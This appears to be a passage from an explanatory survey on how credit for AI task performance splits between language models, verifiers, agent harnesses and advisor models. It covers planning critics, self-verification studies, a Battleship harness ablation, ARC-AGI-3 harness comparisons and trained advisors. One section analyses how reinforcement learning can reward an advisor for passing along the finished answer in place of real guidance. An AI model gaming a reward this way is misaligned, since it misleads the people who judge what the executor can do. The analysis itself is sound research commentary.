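Besides guessing plans, the model in the proposal translates them into the formats that the critics require, helps users complete vague requests, and helps experts write down the rules of a domain. In a trial on travel planning, language models successfully wrote some of the critics, so part of the credit for the checking belongs to a language model and part to the people who supervised it. People take part once per domain and once per problem, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the repeated prompting, partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect, in which someone who can recognize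 a good plan keeps prompting until one appears and so acts as the verifier.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best prompting methods solved 0.7% of the travel problems, and the critics raised that about sixfold. Fifteen rounds with a sound plan checker brought the score to 82% in Blocksworld but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, because the model seldom guessed a workable plan there. Kambhampati and colleagues count AlphaGeometry as the same general kind of system.

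### A much stronger guesser

Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Members of the same group tested it, and their results superseded part of their earlier claim. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems without a verifier, compared with 62.6% for the best conventional language model tested. Selection could therefore add almost nothing to o1-preview's score on these problems.

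They therefore moved to harder sets and ran o1-preview with and without a sound verifier that gave feedback. The last column again gives the limit for plain repetition, calculated from the solo score and the number of rounds.

| Problems | o1-preview alone | With verifier | Rounds | Limit for plain repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | 7 | 85% |
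| Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) | 13% | 44% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph coloring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

Valmeekam and colleagues did not include a condition that repeated the question without feedback, which would have separated selection from critique. But in hard Blocksworld the system did better than seven unaided guesses could have done, so the feedback or the record of failed plans probably improved the later guesses. For selection alone to reach 98%, o1-preview would have needed a solo score of about 44%, compared with the 24% it got. In travel and trip planning, the system's scores were almost exactly at the limit for selection alone. Feedback may still have helped there, because repeated guesses normally fall well short of that limit, as GPT-4's did.

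A verifier can also substitute for a better model. In calendar scheduling, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1-preview, solved 94% of problems alone for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, solved 97% for $2.48 with a verifier and up to 50 rounds. However, Fast Downward, a conventional planning program with no language model, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each.

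Newer models can solve more planning problems without help. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner 234 and GPT-3.5 none. A sound checker scored the plans but gave the models no feedback, so the credit belongs to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is therefore out of date, although the conventional planners used far less computing power.

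### Whether newer models can check their own work

GPT-4's collapse was partly due to how it was prompted. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested October 2024 models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.8% with its first plans and 89.3% after criticizing and revising them, with each critique decided by a vote among five verdicts. Using a sound verifier in the same loop gave 91.5%, so the model's own judgment produced nearly all of the available gain.

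Much of this improvement came from the prompt. It contained the puzzle's rules and instructions to look up each action's conditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting situation, which is roughly what a plan-checking program does. On a second set of problems, self-critique with this prompt raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. The score was 74.4% when Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules, 64.0% when they also removed the three-step procedure, and 57.5% when they also removed the instruction to verify each action. The model could follow a checking procedure written by people, but did little useful checking when the prompt only asked for an evaluation.

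A separate self-check adds less for reasoning models. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and measured the gain from verification as the amount by which the verifier's precision exceeded the solver's accuracy. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier of another family, and the stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families. If so, a single output contains both the guessing and the checking, and an ablation that removes only the extra round will miss the contribution of the checking done while solving. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when those answers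 resemble their own, so some errors pass both checks.

Newer systems show the same weakness on mathematical proofs, which are harder to check mechanically unless they are written in a formal language. *QED* (2026), a proof-writing pipeline, first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker often missed subtle flaws, so the developers switched to a more independent one. The model behind *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) judged its own proofs less strictly than a dedicated verifier did, until training rewarded it for accurate self-assessment. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also reports that training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions. Better instructions can help too. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), they brought the mid-sized Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini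 3.1 Pro at grading proofs.

The 2024 result is therefore still a reason for caution about untrained, loosely instructed self-checking, but no longer evidence of a general limit. Results can still depend heavily on the checker, as Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues showed in November 2026 in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. They had small models answer each mathematics problem four times, then asked a checker to choose among the answers whenever they disagreed. They changed the checker but kept the answers, prompt and decision rule fixed. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy on the three benchmarks fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points when the small model checked its own answers and rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points when the much larger gpt-oss-120b checked them. In one case, the small model quoted the condition that a child earns $4 per mowing only after the first four, then approved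 a calculation that counted $4 for every mowing.

The same large checker did better still, gaining 5.6 to 12.7 points, when it could reason freely and name its choice instead of using the checking form that Agrawal and colleagues had designed. They credit the checker for the gain, and the swap supports this, but they did not run the checker alone on the original problems. It might have answered them better than the whole pipeline did, in which case the small models' four attempts only made the result worse.

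## Agent harnesses: a Battleship player and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

A verifier checks only a finished plan, but an agent that takes many actions in a row depends on its harness at every step. A harness can do most of the task itself, as in the Battleship player that plans its moves without calling a language model. It can also make a model perform worse by discarding what the model has already worked out. This happened on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games where the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

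### A Battleship player built in layers

In Battleship, a player fires at the cells of a hidden grid to find ships. For *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Sungwoo Jung and Seonil Son used a version in which the player can also ask questions about where the ships are, and about one observation in ten is false. Each game was played on an 8 by 8 board with 14 ship cells, and the player had 40 shots and 15 questions. Jung and Son built a harness in four layers and measured the win rate as they added each one:

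1. *Belief tracking* keeps 500 guesses about where all the ships are, updates them after every observation, and fires at the cell most likely to hold a ship.
2. *Planning* simulates possible shots and questions and picks the one that should narrow down the arrangements most. It reserves some questions for the early search and some for finishing off ships late in the game.
3. *Symbolic reflection* tracks how well the player's predictions match what happens. After several turns of low confidence, it can make one of a few preset changes of tactics, provided that a simulation predicts an improvement.
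4. *Model-backed revision* has the same trigger, but a small language model from Google's Gemma 4 family can write the change of tactics.

Jung and Son decided in advance that the layer doing the "heavy lifting" would be the one that added most to the win rate. They also measured how accurately each version aimed its shots. The version with the language model was the most accurate, but it won fewer games than the planner. If they had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have reported either result as the main finding.

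Each version played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards. Jung and Son also had language models play alone, with no belief tracker or planner.

| Player | Turns with a language-model call | Win rate | 95% confidence interval | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 0% | 50.0% | 37.1–62.9% | 0 |
| + planning | 0% | 74.1% | 61.1–83.9% | 11.9 |
| + reflection, switched off | 0% | 57.4% | 44.2–69.7% | 8.0 |
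| + reflection, switched on | 0% | 55.6% | 42.4–68.0% | 8.0 |
| + model-backed revision | 4.3% | 53.7% | 40.6–66.3% | 8.9 |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% | 19.1–42.8% | 12.4 |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% | 65.1–86.8% | 14.2 |

By the criterion, planning did the heavy lifting, since it added 24.1 points without a single call to a language model. Jung and Son describe the confidence intervals of the first two versions as non-overlapping, but by their own figures the intervals overlap slightly, between 61.1% and 62.9%. This doesn't undo the result, because two intervals can overlap a little when the difference is still statistically significant. A standard test on 27 wins and 40 wins out of 54 gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. (That test treats the 54 games as independent, which is generous with only 18 boards.)

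It is less certain that the planning itself deserves all of the credit. The belief tracker asked no questions, while the planner asked about 12 per game, so the planner also had more information. Jung and Son reply that the planner chose and timed its questions carefully. But they didn't test a version that asked the same number of questions at random, which would have been the natural replacement test. The next row of the table suggests that the number of questions matters. When they installed the reflection layer but left it switched off, the win rate fell by 16.7 points. Installing it had also changed the rules for using questions, and the player asked only 8 per game. Jung and Son point out this confound and don't count the drop against reflection.

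Reflection had almost no effect on average, but it had large effects on individual boards. It helped when the player had been confused for several turns, and hurt when a brief dip in confidence would have passed on its own. On one board, the player won with reflection on, but used all 40 shots without winning with it off.

The language model's contribution was too small to measure. The player won 29 games with model-backed revision and 30 with reflection switched on. In an earlier run of 18 games, model-backed revision had the best win rate of the settings tried, so the direction of the effect isn't settled. The result is also weak evidence about language models in general, because Jung and Son gave a small model an occasional job in a player that already worked without it. They didn't give that job to gpt-5-mini, which won 77.8% of its games alone, slightly more than the planner.

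A programmer can therefore write the planning into the harness and use no language model, or call a capable enough model on every turn to do the planning itself. Size did not explain the difference between the models that played alone. Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but was not trained to reason at length before answering, won none of its 54 games.

### Why bundled roles cannot be ablated separately

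Jung and Son could measure their layers because each was a separate program with its own inputs and outputs. In many agents, the model instead gets a single prompt on each turn, with instructions to keep track of the situation, choose an action, review its mistakes and revise its plan. It writes one continuous reply, and every part influences what comes after it. If an experimenter deletes the instruction to review mistakes, the model may still review them while choosing an action, in which case the score hardly changes and reviewing looks useless. Or the model may choose worse actions because the review used to repeat the rules. The score then drops, but part of the drop comes from worse planning.

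The experimenter has measured the instruction's effect on the score, which is useful for anyone writing prompts. Bohnet and colleagues made the same kind of measurement when they removed lines from their self-checking prompt for Blocksworld. This measurement doesn't show how much of the score came from reviewing as opposed to planning. Similarly, nobody can divide gpt-5-mini's 42 wins between belief tracking and planning by looking at its results, because the model must have done something like both in the same stretch of reasoning.

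A clean ablation requires separate programs, but separate programs don't guarantee one. The Battleship layers were separate, yet the rules for using questions also changed when the reflection layer was added.

### The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning benchmark made up of games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of such benchmarks, released it in March 2026. The agent isn't told a game's rules or goal and has to learn them by playing. Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. The agent can press a few keys or select a cell, and it sees the new grid after each action. Each game has several levels, and later levels require the agent to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

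*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each completed level by dividing a typical human tester's number of actions by the player's number and squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. If the model needed 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and uncompleted levels count as zero. A score of 38% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 38% of the games.

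ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones on which the foundation tests commercial models, and another 55 that it keeps for a competition. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.50%.

### A harness built by hand

The foundation originally decided that its official leaderboard would use no harness beyond a short common prompt and the program that passes moves back and forth. It reasoned that people can put their own intelligence into a harness. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, so a model connected to it would contribute nothing to the score.

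A less extreme test used harnesses meant to be general. The foundation hired researchers to build them using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to use. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize describes a similar competition entry, in which the model plays by writing and running Python code in a live session.

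The foundation concludes that such harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but not on unfamiliar ones. The two scores fit that explanation if the builders knew TR87. However, TR87 isn't among the three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists as given to them. If they had never seen TR87, their harness transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. That would still be a reason not to rely on the harness, but weaker evidence that familiarity explained its success.

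Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87 with the harness, so it could read the grids and use the controls well enough to play the game. Its score of zero without the harness had some other cause.

### A harness that discarded the model's reasoning

ARC Prize at first looked for that cause in the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize analyzed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and attributed the low scores to three recurring errors in the models' reasoning.

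OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, found another cause when it examined runs by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models of this kind first produce private reasoning, which the user doesn't see, and then a visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two ways in which the official harness made the model forget:

- After every action, it deleted the private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
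- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its early moves and observations too.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, *compaction*, summarizes a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

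Neither setting gave the model any advice about the games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with a newer model. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two settings, so its test doesn't show how much of the 25-point gain came from each.

The model was wrongly blamed for some apparently poor reasoning that occurred because the harness kept deleting its earlier reasoning. The model's own limits also mattered, since it still scored below the average human when the harness preserved that reasoning.

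### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize then ran OpenAI's next model both ways on the semi-private games and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The *Standard harness* gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

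| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 80 points. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter, because scores there were already close to 100%. The 99.9% score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% score.

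The bottom row provides some evidence on the question OpenAI's test left open. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the Provider Adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. At that setting, most of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The Standard harness also did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to reason in the visible reply, which this harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain this reversal, and its *Official Testing Policy* is to use a single run for each score, so it could be partly chance.

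News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that the outlet publishing this correction had made the same comparison.

The correction is right, but the headline goes too far the other way. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing only the model accounts for 55 of the 92 points between the two published figures. The other 37 came from changing Astra's harness. Changing the harness first would probably divide the points differently, but nobody has published a Provider Adapter score for Sol on the semi-private games. In OpenAI's test on the public games, better memory gave Sol 25 points, which suggests that the harness would account for about 25 points and the model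 for about 67. This estimate is rough because the games differ, and ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but describes them as harder in its current policy. In either order, the newer model accounts for more of the difference than the harness.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it works the same way for every company's model. All the information needed to solve a game passes through it, and the model has to select what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to do this. A developer's own memory features are harder to inspect. For example, even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra. When two companies' models each run with their own adapters, the comparison is partly between two memory systems.

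OpenAI argues that a benchmark should test a model under the conditions its developer trained it for. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that deletes this reasoning applies the same rule to every model, but it especially hurts models that rely on it. The resulting scores also understate how well the product will perform for customers, which would be a more serious error if the benchmark measured a dangerous ability.

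The comparison with people doesn't settle which harness is fairer. ARC Prize aims to give humans and AI systems the same test. People remember what they were just thinking, and the Provider Adapter comes closer to that than the Standard harness does. But the human testers had no scratch pad, while a model in the Standard harness can keep written notes. Astra used its notes well, inventing a compact code for object positions and planned moves.

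The Provider Adapter score is more useful for deciding whether to use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, while the Standard score is more useful for comparing how well models do with the same limited memory. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately and labels each result with its harness. By default, it gives models no extra tools such as code execution, and it promises to declare any exception.

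Publishing both scores matters because the gaps between models depend on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures from December. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With a Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from about 20 points to 2.5. This doesn't necessarily mean that the two models are nearly equal, because GPT-6.2 Astra can't score above 100%.

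### Supplying a strategy or preserving the model's work

The Duke harness and the Provider Adapter both greatly increased scores, but they raise different questions about credit. When a harness supplies a strategy, some of the credit for its ideas about how to play belongs to the people who wrote it. The Provider Adapter mostly keeps the model from losing ideas it has already had. Unlike an advisor model, it adds no other model's ideas about the game. It isn't entirely passive, though, because compaction involves some choice about what to leave out of the summary.

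An experimenter can separate the clearest cases by replacing the language model with a program that makes random moves. If the score stays the same, the harness produced it. The Battleship planner would still win 74.1% of its games because it never used a language model, and the program that replays human moves would still score 100%. The Provider Adapter would only preserve a record of random moves, and ARC Prize designed its games so that random play almost never gets past the opening levels.

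The test doesn't settle cases where a harness supplies a method but needs a capable model to carry it out. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness, which has the model write a program to predict what each action will do. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan one action at a time. If a prediction turns out wrong, the harness stops and reports the mismatch to the model. Humans designed this procedure, which resembles the way a scientist tests a theory, but the model has to come up with the theory of each game.

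On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a harness that already lets it keep notes and run programs, and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema in turn, using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took human testers the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Model describes the game in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
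| No check against past observations | 62.3% |
| No planning tool | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Stopping when a prediction fails mattered most. Without it, 58% of all actions came after a prediction in the current plan had already failed. The four losses can't be added up to divide the credit among the parts, because the parts depend on one another. A planning tool that searches inside a program is of little use if the program is wrong, and the check against past observations exposes many of the errors.

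Credit is harder to assign for an earlier Schema result. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% from two models together. Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. Zeng and colleagues stated this rule openly, but part of the result still came from using the scores to choose between attempts, much as the early work on self-correction used an answer key. The later 99.2% comes from Fable 5 alone, so it is much easier to interpret.

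ARC Prize's worry about human strategies applies most to methods that work only on its own games, and there is some evidence that Schema is more general. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a different kind of game, the text games with hidden rules in DiG-bench. With Schema, the model won 19, 20 and 21 of the 21 public games at three increasing levels of reasoning effort, compared with 11, 16 and 19 with a basic harness. Schema helped least at the highest level.

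A successful system may also combine too many changes for any one to get the credit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Its agents record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once. Frieder also compressed the language model to fit the permitted hardware, and one submission switched to differently trained weights after six hours. Frieder attributes the performance to the combination of many such choices.

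The line between model and harness can also move over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Researchers first added it from outside, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas from harnesses to follow the same path. It also accepts that a company's model may already use tools behind its interface that outsiders can't see. Once a procedure like Schema's is inside the model, nobody outside the company can switch it off, so its contribution becomes as hard to isolate as that of gpt-5-mini's planning in Battleship.

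## Advisors and trained prompters: a second model writes the guidance

Unlike the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's own ideas, an advisor is a second model that contributes ideas of its own. It writes guidance for a task, and the executor reads the guidance and produces the final output. Developers use advisors to adapt models that they can't retrain. A company that rents GPT-5 over the internet can't access its weights, but it can train a small model to write advice and add that advice to GPT-5's prompt. Papers on the method tend to report the result as an improvement in the executor.

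### How an advisor learns from the executor's results

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models as advisors by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several different pieces of advice, for example eight.
2. The executor, whose weights stay fixed, answers the task once with each piece of advice.
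3. A program or a judge model scores each answer.
4. The training procedure makes the advice behind above-average answers more likely and the advice behind below-average answers less likely.

The procedure sets how strongly to reinforce each piece of advice by taking the score of the resulting answer, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the advice behind each right answer gets about +1 and the advice behind each wrong answer gets about −1.

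This calculation ignores what the advice contains. "Multiply before you add" and "the answer is 1848" earn the same reward if the executor then writes 1848.

Training can even reward the advisor for handing over the answer rather than giving guidance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisor can solve 80% of the problems and the executor copies an answer correctly 98% of the time. Handing over answers succeeds on about 78% of problems. If the advisor can name the right method for 90% of the problems, and the executor applies it correctly 70% of the time, guidance succeeds on only 63%. If the advisor could solve only 40% of the problems, handing over answers would succeed on about 39%, less often than guidance. The incentive to hand over answers is therefore strongest when the advisor is the better problem-solver, which is also when crediting the executor is most misleading.

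### Taxes, Kalamang and mathematics

Training an advisor takes many calls to the executor. Asawa and colleagues give the example of 200 tasks, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice each time, which comes to 32,000 calls. They therefore trained with cheap executors and then gave the finished advisors to stronger models. These are their main results on two tasks:

| Task | Executor | Alone | With trained advisor | Gain |
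|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8 | 76.8 | 12.0 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 | 18.4 |
| Kalamang translation, similarity score | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 |

In the tax task, the executor receives a person's tax details and the complete filing instructions, and has to calculate the payment or refund. There were only 25 test problems, all from the easiest level. GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points therefore amounts to fewer than five problems. (The percentages aren't multiples of 4, so they must be averages over repeated runs. Repeating a run reduces the luck in the model's answers but not the luck in which 25 problems were chosen.)

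The executor also revises its first attempt at each tax problem after the advisor comments on it. This second try did not help by itself. With an untrained advisor and the same procedure, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 64.8% to 52.0%, so the gain came from what the advisor learned in training.

The executor translates a sentence into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material for models to learn from, using translations of similar fragments. The score measures how closely its translation matches the correct one, character by character, and a human expert scores 51.6. An untrained advisor left GPT-4o mini at 33.2, so receiving a message was not enough to help. The trained advisor helped the weakest executor most and GPT-5 least. The three executors scored between 33 and 46 alone, and between 45 and 48 with its advice.

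Asawa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's small gain to its already knowing most of what the advisor had learned. That fits their result on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a trained advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. They suggest there was nothing useful for it to learn. Much of the knowledge behind GPT-4o mini's gain on Kalamang therefore probably came from the advisor. But the scores don't show what form that knowledge took in the advisor's messages. If the advisor had written nearly complete translations and every executor had copied them with small corrections, the advised scores would also have been close together.

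The tax results need a different explanation because the stronger executor gained more. Its prompt already contained the rules. The advisor may have learned which rules models tend to misapply, and GPT-5.2 may have been better at acting on the warnings. Or the advisor may have corrected the final figure itself after seeing the first attempt.

The advisor's score when working alone would help decide between these explanations, but Asawa and colleagues don't report one, even in their appendices. The closest comparison is a separate experiment on Kalamang, in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to translate directly and raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Without that training but with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor, the same model scored 39.0. A small model can therefore learn to translate Kalamang almost as well by itself as GPT-4o mini does with advice. This result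 makes it plausible that an advisor could do much of the translating, but doesn't prove that one did.

A fair solo baseline would train the advisor's starting model to answer directly, with the same examples and rewards. Asking the finished advisor for an answer could underestimate its ability to solve the task alone, because its training rewarded it for advising.

Asawa and colleagues take the advisors' success with new executors as evidence that the advice is useful and easy to interpret. The advice probably is, but advice that contained the finished answer would also transfer well, since any competent executor can copy an answer.

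### Advice that contains most of the work

Examples of the advice show both possibilities. In one task, the system writes reviews for five named users, each with a preferred length that the executor isn't told. The advisor must learn these lengths from the reward, which is 1/(1 + |*L* − *P*|/*P*) for a review of *L* words when the user prefers *P*.

For a user who prefers ten-word reviews, the trained advisor recommended about 8–10 words on *Frankenstein* and offered an example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." That sentence has 11 words, so an executor that copied it would earn a reward of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The pipeline's average reward on this task was 0.94. For a user who prefers 1,000 words, the same advisor asked for a 1,000-word review and suggested what to cover. It could not write that review itself because its instructions limited it to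 three or four sentences.

The advisor helped here even when it left the writing to the executor. In a version with 100 users, giving the executor everyone's preferences in one long prompt raised the reward only from 0.62 to 0.63. With an advisor that picked out what mattered for each user, the reward was 0.85.

In software repair, training seems to have had the opposite effect on the advice. For one bug, the untrained advisor gave a diagnosis and code for a possible fix, while the trained advisor gave a single command to search for the relevant lines. One example can't establish a trend, but the reward rule and the results suggest why training might favor shorter guidance. The reward was 0 for an unsolved problem and between 0.5 and 1 for a solved one, with more for fewer steps, so an advisor that often proposes wrong fixes can get a higher reward by telling the executor where to look. The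 untrained advisor reduced the average for the executor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the executor averaged 14.4 steps and again solved 61.2%.

(The abstract of the paper credits Gemini 3 Pro with a 24.6% reduction in steps. According to the main text, Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, which is a reduction of 17%. The 24.6% matches the figures for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

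Designers can also restrict what an advisor says. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained advisors that fill in a form, choosing most entries from fixed lists of strategies and reminders. A stronger model wrote the training examples using the correct answers and the executor's failures, but the finished advisor receives only the task. If no strategy beat the executor's normal approach on a training task, the form for that task recommended no change of strategy.

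An 8-billion-parameter advisor raised a research agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6% on FrontierFinance, a benchmark of financial research questions. The agent belongs to Samaya, Koyluoglu's employer. A form that names sources, tools and points to cover can't contain a finished financial report, so the executor must still have done the research.

The form is less restrictive for simulated shopping, where the advisor copies details such as "green" and "xx-large" from the customer's request and presents them as buttons to click. Success rose from 3.8% to 23.2% on 500 test tasks, and Koyluoglu reports that copying these values helped. The advisor found no new information, but it did part of the executor's job by working out which buttons the request required.

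### Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic began offering a ready-made version of this arrangement in April 2026. The advisor is a larger general-purpose model, with no special training for the executor or the task. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the product's documentation, describes how a consultation works:

1. The executor decides that it wants advice and makes a call with no content. It can't choose what to ask.
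2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and what the executor has written so far.
3. The advisor reasons privately and writes a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens (pieces of words) long. It has no tools of its own.
4. The server discards the advisor's private reasoning and passes the advice to the executor, which continues the task.

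Asawa and colleagues had tried letting the executor decide when to ask, and found that strong models rarely did. Anthropic reports a similar problem in coding tasks and suggests prompts to correct it. One prompt, which requires Haiku to consult the advisor before it changes any file, raised Haiku's success on a coding benchmark by about 7.5 points, but a close variant lowered the score on a web research benchmark by about 4 points. The advisor was available with or without the prompt, so whoever writes the instructions about when to consult it also affects the result.

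The suggested prompts also tell the executor to give the advice "serious weight" and not to treat passing one of its own tests as evidence that the advice is wrong. The executor may still depart from the advice if a step fails or a source contradicts it.

On BrowseComp, advice from Opus 4.6 more than doubled Haiku 4.5's score, to 41.2%. Anthropic reports that this was still 29% below the score of the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 working alone, which puts Sonnet at about 58%. The advisor had no web access, so it could help Haiku plan a search or recognize an answer in the transcript, but couldn't look anything up. This may be one reason the pair scored so far below Opus 4.6 working with its own tools.

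The current documentation advertises "close to advisor-solo quality", but neither it nor the launch announcement gives the advisor's solo score. The announcement reports that Sonnet scored 2.7 points higher on a coding benchmark with an Opus advisor than alone, but the solo run used extended reasoning, while the run with the advisor had reasoning turned off and a special prompt. The 2.7-point gain is therefore the combined effect of all three changes. The test with Haiku isolates the advisor's effect better, because both runs had reasoning off and neither used the special prompt.

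Later tests with newer models include all three scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro, at 63% of the cost. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, this comparison comes from 482 tasks, on which Sonnet alone scored just over 75%, the pair 84% and Fable alone 92%.

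Sonnet alone reached about 82% of Fable's performance, and with roughly one consultation per task it reached 92%. The advice closed only about half of the 17-point gap between the two models.

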